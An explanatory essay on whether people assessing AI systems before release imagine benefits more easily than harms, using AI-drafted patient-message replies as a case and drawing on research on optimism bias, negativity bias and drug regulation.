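# Why benefits are easier to imagine than harms when AI risks are assessed in advance

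## Benefits and harms in assessments made before release

Before an organisation releases an AI system, someone usually has to work out what benefits and harms it will bring. Judging these effects before anyone can observe them is called prospective assessment. Tests settle part of the question. A developer can measure how often a model answers medical questions correctly, or how readily it gives out dangerous instructions. But the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark scores alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. To fill that gap, assessors imagine how people will use the system and what the consequences will be.

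Assessments made before an AI system's release inform decisions about releasing, buying and regulating it, so it matters whether assessors imagine benefits more easily than harms. Assessors who overlook harms will approve systems that ought to wait, and they will hold back useful systems if they overlook benefits. It is not obvious that benefits come to mind more easily, because a person whose job is to find faults may think almost entirely about harms.

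### The documents and the people who write them

An impact assessment is a structured process for identifying who a system may affect, how, and what to do about it. The developer, or the organisation that plans to use the system, normally carries it out and reports it to ethics committees, regulators and sometimes the public. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) say the report usually covers the system's intended use, its benefits, its risks and the measures against them. The writer needs to know the training data, the algorithms and the likely effects on society. Bogucka and colleagues also cite a review of more than 300 AI auditing tools, which found far less attention to discovering harms than to measuring technical performance.

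An impact statement is a much shorter text, a passage in a research paper about the work's possible effects on society. The paper's authors write it around the time of submission, first for reviewers and then for other researchers. What they write depends partly on the venue's instructions. In its main-track handbook, NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, does not require a separate section on broader impacts but tells authors to consider negative impacts. ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for language technology conferences, expects a discussion of positive or negative impacts. Two equally thoughtful authors could follow these instructions and list quite different ratios of benefits to harms.

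In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the model card, a one- or two-page record that developers publish with a trained model to describe its uses, performance and limits. They intended it for readers ranging from engineers choosing a model to policymakers and people affected by the model. Their template includes a section on ethical considerations, where the writer is meant to identify who might be harmed, how likely the harm is and how severe it would be, or to note that these are unknown.

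A system card is a longer report, usually from a leading AI developer, on a released system's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), by Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat, compares a model to an engine, and a system, with its interface, filters and monitoring, to the whole car. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards for their frontier models, mainly for customers, researchers and officials. Meta has written 22 that explain to ordinary Facebook and Instagram users how its ranking systems choose what they see.

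A card is mostly a report, whereas a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer typically produces the safety case, and Bengio and colleagues note that developers or regulators can use it to decide whether to deploy the system. A red team is a group of people, either employees or outsiders, whose explicit task is to find how a system fails or how someone could abuse it. They often work before release and report to the developer, who may summarise their findings in a system card. Their starting point differs a good deal from that of a safety case's writer, who sets out to establish that the system is safe enough.

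### One tool, two stories

A clinic may have to decide whether to use an AI tool that drafts replies to patients' messages. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of such tools. A patient writes to the clinic through an online portal, and a language model drafts a reply from the message and often from parts of the patient's record. The clinician edits the draft, or ignores it and writes a new reply. The appeal is easy to see, since the covid pandemic brought a 157% increase in messages over earlier levels, and the volume has stayed high.

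A benefit story is a causal account of how a system leads to a good outcome for someone. Here is one for the clinic.

A family doctor finishes her last appointment and finds thirty messages. One is from a man who saw his iron level on the portal and wants to know whether it is serious. An AI tool has already drafted a reply that explains the result in plain words and mentions a follow-up test. She checks the draft against his record, corrects the date of the test and sends it. Because she spends the evening correcting drafts instead of writing replies from scratch, she goes home less drained, and a year later she still works at the clinic. The man gets a fuller and kinder answer than she would have had the energy to write.

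A harm story is a causal account of how a system leads to a bad outcome for someone. The same evening can supply it.

A woman having chemotherapy writes to her doctor that she has been shivering since lunch and asks whether she can take something for it. An AI drafts a reply that thanks her for getting in touch, explains that many people feel unwell during treatment, and suggests rest, fluids and a call if things get worse. The draft omits the advice she needs, which is to go to hospital at once, because shivering during chemotherapy can be the first sign of a dangerous infection. The doctor, on her twenty-eighth message, finds the draft fluent and considerate, adds a greeting and sends it. The woman waits until morning, by which time the infection has reached her blood, and she spends two weeks in intensive care.

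To predict the benefit with any confidence, the clinic's assessor has to know whether doctors will use the drafts and whether editing is really less work for them than writing. Pilots have since provided some evidence. In *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, a study of an early pilot at Stanford, clinicians used 20% of the drafts on average. Their scores for task load and emotional exhaustion improved, but they spent no less time reading or writing. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* covered 122 physicians and found longer reading times, unchanged reply times and longer replies. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a study from a hospital that does not work in English, clinicians used the draft as a template for 58% of messages. Those who kept much of the text wrote faster,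 but they took longer before acting on a message, which cancelled the gain.

Some drawbacks of software that drafts replies to patients' messages come from messages that nobody would think to include when imagining its benefits. At a large New York health system, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), the software drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered, which added to the text they had to review. Evidence for the most obvious benefit, saving time, has been weak, but there is better evidence that the software reduces effort and exhaustion. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covered 35 studies of drafted replies, found inconsistent time savings but many clinicians who felt less burdened.

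Predicting the harm requires different knowledge, namely how often a draft leaves out urgent advice and how often the doctor fails to notice. On the first point, Mass General Brigham, a hospital group, reported a 2024 study in which six radiation oncologists reviewed replies by GPT-4, then a leading model, to questions from 100 invented cancer patients. They judged that 7.1% of the replies could endanger the patient if nobody edited them, and that 0.6% carried a risk of death, most often because the reply did not urge immediate care. Less serious errors are more common. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports that a physician found errors in 57 of 100 drafts, though the researchers had deliberately stocked the sample with suspect drafts.

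On the second point, the assessor has to borrow evidence from other kinds of work, such as studies of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system without enough scrutiny. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. These results may not carry over directly, because rating a mammogram is not much like answering a message and the researchers planted wrong suggestions in 12 of the last 40 cases. Still, the oncologists in the GPT-4 study also stayed close to the drafts, and their edited replies resembled the model's text more than the replies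 they had written by hand.

As a rough calculation, suppose the clinic receives 1,000 messages a week, doctors use 20% of the drafts, and 7.1% of those, about 14 a week, would be unsafe to send unedited. If doctors overlook one in twenty of these unsafe drafts, fewer than one unsafe reply goes out each week, compared with seven if they overlook half. Every input is doubtful. The 7.1% comes from an old model and invented patients, and doctors presumably discard many of the worst drafts. But raising the share of unsafe drafts that doctors overlook from one in twenty to half is enough to increase the result tenfold, and that share is the input the clinic is least likely to know before it switches the tool on.

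Both stories also depend on what would have happened without the tool. A tired doctor writing her own reply might have missed the infection too. Bengio and colleagues use the term marginal risk for the risk that a release adds to what already exists, and benefits can be measured the same way.

Better models change the odds of benefit and harm, but assessors still have to guess. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) asked six clinicians to rate replies to 51 messages without knowing their source. Replies from two newer systems averaged 4.27 and 4.39 out of five, compared with 2.95 for drafts from the record vendor's own tool. The researchers did not measure editing time or what happened to patients, so the study doesn't show how either story would end. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller,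 Gatto and colleagues (2026) found that language models still struggle to ask patients for further information. In the woman's case, that would have meant asking for her temperature.

### What "comes easier" can mean

Suppose the clinic's manager says that the tool's benefits came to her more easily than its harms. She could mean at least five things, which belong to different stages of the assessment. The stages are generation, which is thinking of a story about what the tool might do; judgement, which is deciding how likely or serious it is; and disclosure, which is writing it down for others.

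| What "easier" means | Stage | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| More benefit stories than harm stories | Generation | Private lists that people write under matched instructions and time limits |
| Less effort in thinking of them | Generation | Ratings of difficulty, response times, the order in which stories arrive |
| More detail in each story | Generation | Counts of causal steps, people and circumstances |
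| A higher probability for benefits | Judgement | Numerical estimates, compared with outcomes where these exist |
| Greater willingness to publish benefits | Disclosure | Private notes or confidential interviews, set beside the published document |

A story can be detailed and still improbable. The chemotherapy story is at least as detailed as the one about the iron test, but it is far less likely to happen on any given evening. Each circumstance a writer adds to a story can only lower the probability that all of it happens. A doctor might also think of harms easily and judge them correctly, but say nothing because her employer has already bought the tool.

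Readers therefore cannot tell from a published document alone at what stage a harm was left out. If staff at the clinic name six ways in which a draft could go wrong and the approved assessment mentions only one, the writer may have forgotten the other five or thought them negligible, or a lawyer may have cut them. Finding out would require the minutes of the meeting or a candid interview. Experiments can isolate generation and judgement, but they reveal little about what a company will print, because a volunteer has nothing to lose by naming a harm. NeurIPS (2026) evidently thinks candour may count against authors, since its reviewing guidelines for evaluations and datasets advise reviewers to reward them, and not punish them, for being open about limitations and negative impacts.

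Counting stories of benefit and harm takes judgement. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* describes an intern who uses a model to summarise the night's events before morning rounds. The summary helps under time pressure, but if the intern relies on it alone, they may miss a brief drop in a patient's oxygen. One researcher could count this story as a harm, while another could count it as both a benefit and a harm. Studies that count stories need a rule for such cases, and results are hard to compare when studies use different rules.

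### When an imbalance is an error

Mitchell and colleagues include a sample card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. They list several welcome uses, such as describing pictures to blind people. Under ethical considerations, they note only that the faces belong to public figures and that the work infers nothing new about them. Elsewhere on the card, they warn against using the model to detect emotions. The card emphasises benefits more than harms, which may be appropriate, since a smile detector for holiday photographs could well do more good than harm.

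Model cards are also subject to a selection effect. Mitchell and colleagues intend them for models that have already passed a review that found the foreseeable benefits greater than the foreseeable risks. Where developers follow that rule, projects that looked harmful never get a card, so a collection of cards will lean towards benefits even if every writer is scrupulous. Counting benefits and harms also doesn't show how much each one matters. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, and one preventable death may outweigh a great many pleasant replies.

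A critic needs a standard outside the document to call the imbalance an error. For the step of coming up with benefits and harms, that standard is what a competent assessor could have foreseen with the information available at the time. Suppose a system has twelve important foreseeable benefits and four such harms. A document that lists nine of the benefits and three of the harms looks lopsided, but it includes three-quarters of each. If another system has five foreseeable benefits and twenty foreseeable harms, a document that lists five of each looks even-handed but omits fifteen harms. The error is the difference between the share of foreseeable benefits listed and the share of foreseeable harms listed, and a reader cannot work that out from the ratio of benefits to harms in the document.

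Nobody has a full list of foreseeable effects, but researchers can approximate part of one. In a study by Chen and colleagues, physicians and researchers who had studied AI-drafted replies brainstormed 37 kinds of error. A language model then reviewed 1,000 real exchanges and proposed 13 more. A physician revised and reorganised the combined list, bringing the total to 59. Part of the growth may come from splitting broad categories, but the experts' first list was clearly incomplete. This does not show that they were biased towards benefits, because nobody ran the same exercise on the tool's advantages, and that list might have been just as incomplete.

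Judging the accuracy of assessments requires comparing many estimates with outcomes, since a harm with a probability of 5% should still happen one time in twenty. Suppose assessors gave a set of benefits a 70% chance each and a set of harms a 5% chance each, and then half the benefits and 15% of the harms occurred. This would look like optimism bias, which means expecting better outcomes than the evidence warrants. It could equally be overconfidence, with every estimate too close to 0% or 100%. A fair test therefore also needs benefits that the assessors thought unlikely and harms that they thought likely. Where outcomes are unknown, inconsistent estimates can still reveal errors. If people give the same harm two different probabilities when only the wording of the question changes, at least one of the answers is wrong.

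Judging what an assessment discloses requires knowing what its writer believed. An assessor who thought a missed infection was a serious possibility, but left it out while including benefits that had no better evidence, has misled her readers even if her own judgement was sound. Some omissions are made for honest reasons, such as keeping an unrepaired security flaw from attackers, so a critic also has to rule out those reasons.

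All these tests depend on some agreement about what counts as a harm, but there may be little. In *Evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for supporting real-world information needs* (2023), twelve physicians judged whether AI answers to 66 clinical questions contained anything wrong enough to hurt a patient. No answer was judged harmful by a majority. But the physicians' agreement was only slightly better than chance, at 0.09 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. A panel with so little agreement could not tell the clinic which harms its assessment should have included.

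## Arguments for and against expecting an imbalance

There are reasons to expect assessments to miss more harms than benefits, or the reverse, even when nobody can list every harm they should have included. Four arguments suggest that assessors will overlook harms, and three suggest that they will overlook benefits. Most come from psychology, economics and the politics of drug approval, so applying them to AI involves some guesswork.

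### Purpose

People build a system to achieve something, so its main benefit is in the plans before anyone assesses it. Harms rarely appear there because they tend to come from uses the designers did not intend, users they did not expect, and interactions with other software or people's habits. The clinic's assessor can learn from the sales brochure that drafted replies should save typing. To think of the chemotherapy case, she has to consider unusual messages, very ill patients and a doctor at the end of a long evening. If she spends an hour listing benefits and an hour listing harms, she will probably find a larger share of the benefits than of the harms.

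*Judgment under Uncertainty*, a paper by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes a simpler search problem. More English words have R as their third letter than begin with R, but most people think the reverse, because it is much easier to search memory by first letter. A system's purpose may likewise give an assessor somewhere to start. The comparison is loose, because people already know the words, whereas an assessor has to imagine events that have not happened.

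However, a stated purpose reveals only the intended benefits, and unplanned benefits are as hard to find as unplanned harms. A buyer of drafting software, for example, would probably think of saved time before reduced exhaustion. A purpose also suggests some harms, since a tool meant to give patients good advice can obviously give them bad advice. The argument from stated purpose therefore supports an imbalance only if unintended effects are harmful more often than helpful. This extra premise seems likely to hold for many systems, because nobody selects unintended effects for being good, as designers do with intended ones.

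### The arithmetic of failure

Suppose a drafted reply helps a patient only if ten steps all go right, from retrieving the correct record to the doctor's final check. If each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, all ten succeed about 90.4% of the time (0.99¹⁰), so the process fails about 9.6% of the time. An assessor who considers the steps one by one and ignores any risk of 1% or less will overlook this combined failure rate.

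If each of *n* independent steps succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − *p*ⁿ. When each step succeeds 99% of the time, that chance is about 18% for 20 steps and just over 50% for 69. For a ten-step process to fail only 1% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

People also tend to misjudge these combinations. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment by Bar-Hillel in which participants chose between bets on drawing marbles from a bag, with each marble returned after it was drawn.

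| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Seven red marbles in a row from a bag that is 90% red | 48% |
| One red marble from a bag that is half red | 50% |
| At least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that is 10% red | 52% |

Most participants preferred the first bet to the second and the second to the third, which is the reverse of the correct order. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to anchoring, in which people start from the probability of a single draw and adjust it too little. They applied the idea to planning. A new product succeeds only if every event in a series goes well, so people overestimate its chances, while a nuclear reactor can malfunction if any essential part fails, so people underestimate the danger.

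The psychologist John Fisk disputes the mechanism. He theorizes that most people estimate the chance of two events both happening by starting with the chance of the less likely one and adjusting it up or down more or less at random. But if people did this with ten steps, they would still start at 99%, and their estimates would usually be far above 90.4%.

The 9.6% figure depends on the ten steps failing independently, which they may not do. If a single fault, such as a network outage, caused every failure, all ten steps would fail together and the overall failure rate would be only 1%. The rate would reach 10% if no two failures ever coincided, so 9.6% is close to the worst case.

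Not every failure is a harm, since a doctor who deletes a useless draft loses only a few seconds. The chemotherapy story also requires several things to go wrong in turn, so people who overestimate the probability of such chains should overestimate this one. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, add that a combination of events can seem more representative than one of the events alone. A detailed harm story may therefore wrongly seem more likely than a simple statement that some patient will be harmed.

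If both findings apply to AI assessments, assessors will underestimate the chance that something goes wrong somewhere and overestimate the chance of a disaster that a colleague has just described. Both are errors in judging how likely harms are, and the arithmetic alone is no reason to think that harms are harder to imagine.

### Distance

Assessors think most readily about people they know or meet. If the people at the meeting mostly gain from a system and the people it harms are elsewhere, the assessors will overlook some of the harms. At the clinic, the manager and the doctors can explain what they want from drafted replies, but the woman having chemotherapy will not be at the meeting.

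The French economist Frédéric Bastiat made a similar point in 1850, in *What Is Seen and What Is Not Seen*. A boy breaks a window, and his father pays a glazier six francs to replace it. The onlookers console the father by saying that broken windows keep glaziers in work. But the father would otherwise have spent the six francs on something else, perhaps a pair of shoes, so a shoemaker has lost a sale. The onlookers can see the glazier's gain but not the shoemaker's loss, which the shoemaker himself does not know about.

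Distance may also affect harms and benefits differently. In *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, Rozin and Royzman (2001) suggest that as events approach in space or time, bad ones become more negative faster than good ones become more positive. If so, harms would lose more of their force than benefits when both are far away. Rozin and Royzman call the evidence minimal, and the clearest demonstrations come from experiments on animals, so this is a weak basis for conclusions about a committee buying software.

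Bastiat's chapter on machines shows how distance can have the opposite effect. A man who employs two workers devises an arrangement of ropes and weights that halves the labour, and he dismisses one of them. Everyone can see that the worker has lost his job, but few people notice the franc that the employer saves and spends elsewhere, or the lower prices that customers pay once competitors copy the machine. Bastiat also argues that the saved money necessarily pays for other work. That is a much stronger claim, but the dispersed benefits are hard to see whether or not it is true. The man with the iron result, who gained from the drafted reply, was not at the clinic's meeting either. Distance therefore makes benefits easier to imagine than harms only when the people present are mostly those who gain.

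### Incentives and motivated reasoning

A developer usually earns money by releasing a system, and the employees who assess it may depend on the developer for their pay and promotion. These incentives can distort an assessment. An employee may leave out a harm she knows about. She may also engage in motivated reasoning, which means searching harder for reasons to believe a welcome conclusion and scrutinising unwelcome evidence more severely. Her assessment may then be lopsided even if she writes down everything she believes.

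Some evidence suggests that drug companies disclose hazards selectively. Seidman (1977), in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, reports that manufacturers made broader claims for their drugs and gave less information about hazards in Latin America, where regulation was looser, than in the United States. The companies presumably knew the same things about their drugs in both places. If so, they had thought of the hazards and chose not to mention them where they didn't have to.

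Harms can also be expensive for a developer. Lawsuits and lost customers give it a reason to find defects before release, and a manager who wants a product to succeed may worry more than anyone about how it could fail. Seidman thought these pressures were too weak in the market for prescription drugs, partly because doctors and patients could not easily check a manufacturer's claims. The pressures should be strongest for harms that someone can trace to the company. So a developer may search carefully for bugs that would anger its customers but hardly look for small losses spread among people who never use the product.

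The imbalance might persist even without the incentive. Tversky and Kahneman report that several of the errors they describe persisted when participants were paid for correct answers. An assessor with nothing to gain could still misjudge a ten-step process, and might share the optimism bias that psychologists study in people thinking about their own futures.

### Negativity bias

There is also a large body of psychological work on why harms might dominate. Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001) propose that bad events, such as losing money or receiving criticism, affect people more than good ones. Rozin and Royzman call this negativity bias. Besides the effect of distance, they distinguish three forms of it:

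- **Potency:** a bad event has more effect than an equally large good one. In one study of American presidential elections, economic downturns cost the governing party votes, while upturns had virtually no effect.
- **Dominance:** a mixture of good and bad seems worse than the sum of its parts. Suppose that losing $100 feels exactly as bad as winning $150 feels good. If doing both still leaves a person unhappy, the loss has dominated.
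- **Differentiation:** people have more varied ways of thinking and talking about bad things, including a richer vocabulary.

Potency and dominance affect how people weigh benefits and harms they have already thought of. A clinic might reject the drafting tool because of one frightening case, even if it agreed that the expected benefits were larger. Differentiation is more relevant to thinking of harms in the first place, since someone with more words for bad outcomes may imagine them in more detail. But having more words for suffering would not necessarily help a doctor foresee that a drafted reply might be missing a sentence.

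Rozin and Royzman themselves say that negativity bias is "far from universal". They cite evidence that people use positive words more often and view the world positively overall. They also describe a "positivity offset", a tendency to treat fairly neutral things as mildly good, and cite evidence that bad outweighs good only when both are strong. Peeters and colleagues suggest one explanation, which is that bad events are rarer but more urgent, so it makes sense to expect good outcomes while watching for danger.

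The same person could have both tendencies. An assessor who starts with a mildly favourable view of a new tool might think of few harms, but then give a serious harm great weight once somebody raises it. A study that recorded only her final verdict would not show how few harms she had thought of at first.

### Visible victims and unseen beneficiaries

The best-known argument that officials neglect benefits comes from drug regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can mistakenly approve a harmful drug or keep a good one off the market. In *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, the economists Daniel Klein and Alexander Tabarrok argue that officials face much worse consequences for the first mistake. If an approved drug kills a child, reporters interview the parents and Congress holds hearings, but if a child dies for want of an unapproved drug, the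 parents may never learn that the drug existed. The first mistake also tends to get corrected because the injuries prompt a review, while the second can continue unnoticed for years.

A congressional hearing in 1973 shows how hard it can be to argue for people who would have benefited. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, Congress required manufacturers to prove that new drugs worked. According to the economics website Econlib, the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that the law had reduced the number of effective new drugs from 43 a year to 16. Seidman recounts that at the hearing, Senator Nelson challenged Peltzman to name "just one significant drug" that was available in Britain but not in the United States. Peltzman replied that he was not a pharmacologist and that his estimate depended as much on drugs that companies had never developed. Nobody could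 have named those drugs or the patients they would have helped. The FDA disputed his conclusion on other grounds, saying that the decline had begun before 1962 and that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about the same.

Klein and Tabarrok also quote Henry Miller, who led the FDA team reviewing a new form of insulin in the early 1980s. His team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. This is one anecdote from a critic of the agency. Even if it is typical, it is poor evidence that benefits are difficult to imagine, because the supervisor recognized the benefit and still declined to act on it.

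Critics sometimes blame regulators for delay. In October 1988, AIDS activists demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters against slow approvals, which Klein and Tabarrok acknowledge as an exception. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter found a broader pattern in a statistical study that controlled for many clinical factors. Reviews were faster for diseases with wealthier patient organisations and more media coverage. He told the Harvard Gazette (2002) that the FDA is slow because it fears visible mistakes, but that it approves arthritis drugs faster than asthma drugs because arthritis patients tend to be older, richer and more politically active. In *Prescription for Error?* (Harvard Magazine, 2008), he said that investors and patient groups criticise the agency once a deadline comes up.

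Such criticism continues in *FDA Delays Have Consequences My Daughter Can't Survive* (Milburn, 2026), which blames the agency's delays for deaths from rare diseases such as Sanfilippo syndrome, which Milburn's daughter has. In *Lessons Learned from our Roundtable with Rare Disease Advocates* (2026), FDA leaders described a meeting with 15 advocates. *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (Jensen, 2026) reports that the agency had a new review plan for these drugs in October.

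These families already know they are ill and which treatment they want, whereas most people who would benefit from an unreleased AI system don't know that they would. If the clinic rejects the drafting tool and the family doctor resigns a year later, neither she nor her patients will have much reason to blame the decision. The argument about unseen beneficiaries should therefore be strongest for new products whose benefits are spread among many people, and weakest where future users have already organised.

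### The difficulty of describing good futures

Holden Karnofsky, in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, argues that a much better world is hard to describe attractively. A world without conflict sounds dull. A detailed picture of daily life suits only some people, so a world where everyone lives that way sounds uniform and even oppressive. And readers who value many things about their present lives without naming them will feel that an unfamiliar life lacks something. Karnofsky discusses *Walden Two*, a novel about a community whose members work four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on art, sport and study. He thought almost every sentence of a summary described an improvement, but when he pictured the community as a whole, he imagined fake smiles and half-hearted tennis.

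A writer can avoid some of these problems by being less specific and promising that everyone will be free to live as they choose. When Karnofsky surveyed several hundred people about various utopias, a description of this kind scored best, but none of the utopias averaged even four out of five. Readers also find such descriptions hard to picture. Carlsmith (2021) identifies a similar dilemma in *Actually possible*. Concrete utopias often resemble the present with a few changes, while utopias that stress how incomprehensible perfection would be lose their emotional appeal.

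The survey measured how much people liked the descriptions, not how easily they could think of them. Karnofsky also attributes the problem to the way people describe utopias and tries to solve it in a sequel, *Visualizing Utopia*. More importantly, AI assessments seldom concern whole societies. It is easy to picture a doctor going home less tired, and the story is attractive without any changes to her family or friendships. The argument is much more persuasive for forecasts about AI transforming the world than for an assessment of software that drafts replies.

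### Predictions by role

Builders, regulators and members of the public differ in what they know, what they gain and what others blame them for, so the arguments lead to different predictions for each group.

| Role | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | Lists a larger share of the foreseeable benefits than of the harms, especially harms to people who do not use the system; underestimates the chance of failure across many steps; publishes fewer harms than it names in private | Private lists, made with equal time for each, that are equally complete; published harms that match private ones |
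| Regulator | Gives more weight to a harm that critics could trace to an approval than to an equally large benefit lost through delay, unless the people who would benefit have organised | Equal weight for both, even when nobody is campaigning for release |
| General public | Mildly favourable towards a familiar tool, but more negative about sweeping changes or after hearing of a vivid harm | The same balance of hopes and fears for everyday tools as for AI in general |

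The prediction for the public is the least certain, because people who use a tool every day may know its faults better than its builder does. Surveys of attitudes to AI can test this prediction only if they include questions about particular tools as well as AI as a whole.

Giving the same people different roles would be more informative than comparing builders with regulators. Those groups differ in training and temperament as well as incentives, so comparing them would not show which cause is responsible. If engineers listed many more harms when someone paid them to find faults, their earlier omissions would be partly due to incentives or to their assigned task. Paying them the same amount under both instructions would separate these two explanations. The arithmetic error should persist in either role unless someone makes them multiply the probabilities.

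## Experiments on optimism about future events

Psychologists have been testing for more than forty years whether people expect the future to go better than it does. Most of their experiments are about the participants' own lives, such as their health, careers and homework, rather than AI, but they are still relevant to two of the stages of an assessment. Some test whether good events come to mind more readily than bad ones (generation), and others test whether people overestimate the chance of good events and underestimate the chance of bad ones (judgement).

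### Comparing one's own chances with other people's

Weinstein (1980), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, asked 258 college students how their own chances of experiencing 42 events compared with those of their classmates. The events included professional recognition and a stomach ulcer. On average, the students thought that good events were more likely to happen to them than to others, and that bad events were less likely. Any one student could have been right, since some people are healthier than their classmates, but the class as a whole could not have better chances than its own average.

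Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn (2011) later published a critique under the same main title, arguing that unbiased people could produce such results for purely statistical reasons. The answer scale alone can produce them. Suppose that 10 people in a group of 100 will get an illness, and that a perfect test has told each person whether they will. A researcher asks everyone to compare their risk with the average on a scale from −3 (much lower) to +3 (much higher). The 90 healthy people correctly answer −3 and the other 10 correctly answer +3, so the average is −2.4, which looks like extreme optimism even though nobody has made a mistake. In percentage points the answers would cancel out, because 90 people are 10 points below the average risk and 10 people are 90 points above it, but the scale records both gaps as a 3.

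Real people have no such test, but anyone who knows something about their own risk will push the average in the same direction. The problem arises for rare bad events. If a misfortune struck 90 people in 100, the same arithmetic would make the group look pessimistic, and researchers have indeed found cases in which people rate their own prospects as worse than average.

Even if the students were truly optimistic, it is unclear what this implies for AI. They thought misfortunes were more likely to happen to their classmates than to themselves. An assessor at the clinic who reasoned this way would underestimate the drafting tool's risks to herself. She would underestimate the risks to patients only if she thought of the tool as hers and believed it was less likely to fail than other clinics' tools.

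### Recalled pasts and imagined futures

Weinstein supplied the events, so his results don't show which events people would have thought of unprompted. The psychologists Ian Newby-Clark and Michael Ross asked participants to come up with events from their own past and future. Participants recalled a mixture of good and bad events but imagined almost uniformly good futures. Other researchers have since found that imagined events are more positive than remembered ones in several settings, including when people respond to a cue word and when events come to mind involuntarily.

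This is fairly direct evidence that people find it easier to think of good events than bad ones, at least in their own lives. It doesn't show that the lists were wrong. People plan holidays and weddings but not burglaries, so a sensible person asked about next year will start with the events already planned. The plans for an AI system likewise include its intended benefits.

Imagined good events may also feel more real than bad ones. In *Neural mechanisms mediating optimism bias* (2007), Tali Sharot and colleagues scanned people's brains while they imagined events in their future. Imagining good events produced more activity than imagining bad ones in the amygdala and part of the anterior cingulate cortex, which help process emotion. Participants also reported a weaker sense of living through the bad events. If people who assess AI risks respond the same way, they may imagine harms less vividly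 than benefits, even when they list as many of each. But someone can imagine a harm faintly and still estimate its probability accurately, and brain activity doesn't show whether an estimate is too low.

### Revising estimates after good and bad news

People regularly find out that their hopes were too high, so it is puzzling that they stay optimistic. Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011), in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, proposed that people learn more from good news than from bad. They tested 19 people with what psychologists now call the belief-updating task:

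1. The participant reads a short description of a bad event, such as cancer or robbery, and estimates the chance that it will happen to them.
2. The screen shows the base rate, meaning how often the event happens to people in similar circumstances. If the participant guessed 40% for cancer and the base rate is 30%, this is good news. For someone who guessed 10%, the same base rate is bad news.
3. After going through 80 events, the participant estimates their own chance of each one again.
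4. The researchers measure how far each estimate moved, which they call the update, and compare the updates after good news with those after bad news.

In the researchers' illustration, the person who began at 40% drops to 31%, while the person who began at 10% rises only to 14%. Fifteen of the 19 participants showed this pattern. For each extra point of gap between their first estimate and the base rate, participants moved their estimates about 0.72 points after good news but only 0.33 after bad news. They remembered the base rates equally well after good and bad news, so they had not just forgotten the bad news.

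Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, argued that the method was inappropriate and that unbiased people could produce the same pattern. One difficulty is deciding what counts as bad news. Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, defend the task but illustrate this difficulty with someone who puts her own risk of robbery at 10% and the risk for similar people at 40%. She then learns that the true figure for similar people is 30%. The task classifies this as bad news because 30% is more than 10%, even though the figure shows that robbery is rarer than she thought.

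Bayes' rule gives the size of the change she should make. A 10% risk is odds of 1 to 9, and a 40% risk is odds of 2 to 3, so she believes her odds are one-sixth of the average. The true average of 30% is odds of 3 to 7. One-sixth of that is 1 to 14, or a risk of about 6.7%. If she reasons perfectly, she lowers her estimate from 10% to 6.7%, and the researchers record her as having become more optimistic after bad news.

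Another difficulty is that people have more room to revise their estimates in one direction than in the other. Suppose a bad event has a base rate of 20%. Five people guess their own risk roughly at random, and each then moves that guess halfway towards the base rate.

| First estimate | News | Second estimate | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Bad | 15% | 5 points |
| 30% | Good | 25% | 5 points |
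| 50% | Good | 35% | 15 points |
| 70% | Good | 45% | 25 points |
| 90% | Good | 55% | 35 points |

The average update is 20 points after good news and 5 after bad news, although all five people followed the same rule. If the event were pleasant, such as winning a prize, the "good news" and "bad news" labels would swap and the same people would look like pessimists.

Shah and colleagues found that reversal when they used both kinds of event. Their participants seemed optimistic about bad events and pessimistic about good ones, which is hard to reconcile with a general preference for good news. Garrett and Sharot replied that the reversal was itself an artefact. Most of the events in those experiments had low base rates, as in the table. When Garrett and Sharot simulated people who updated at random, the base rates Shah and colleagues had used produced a significant reversal in all 1,000 simulations.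 Base rates centred on 50% produced a significant difference in only about 5% of simulations, the rate expected by chance.

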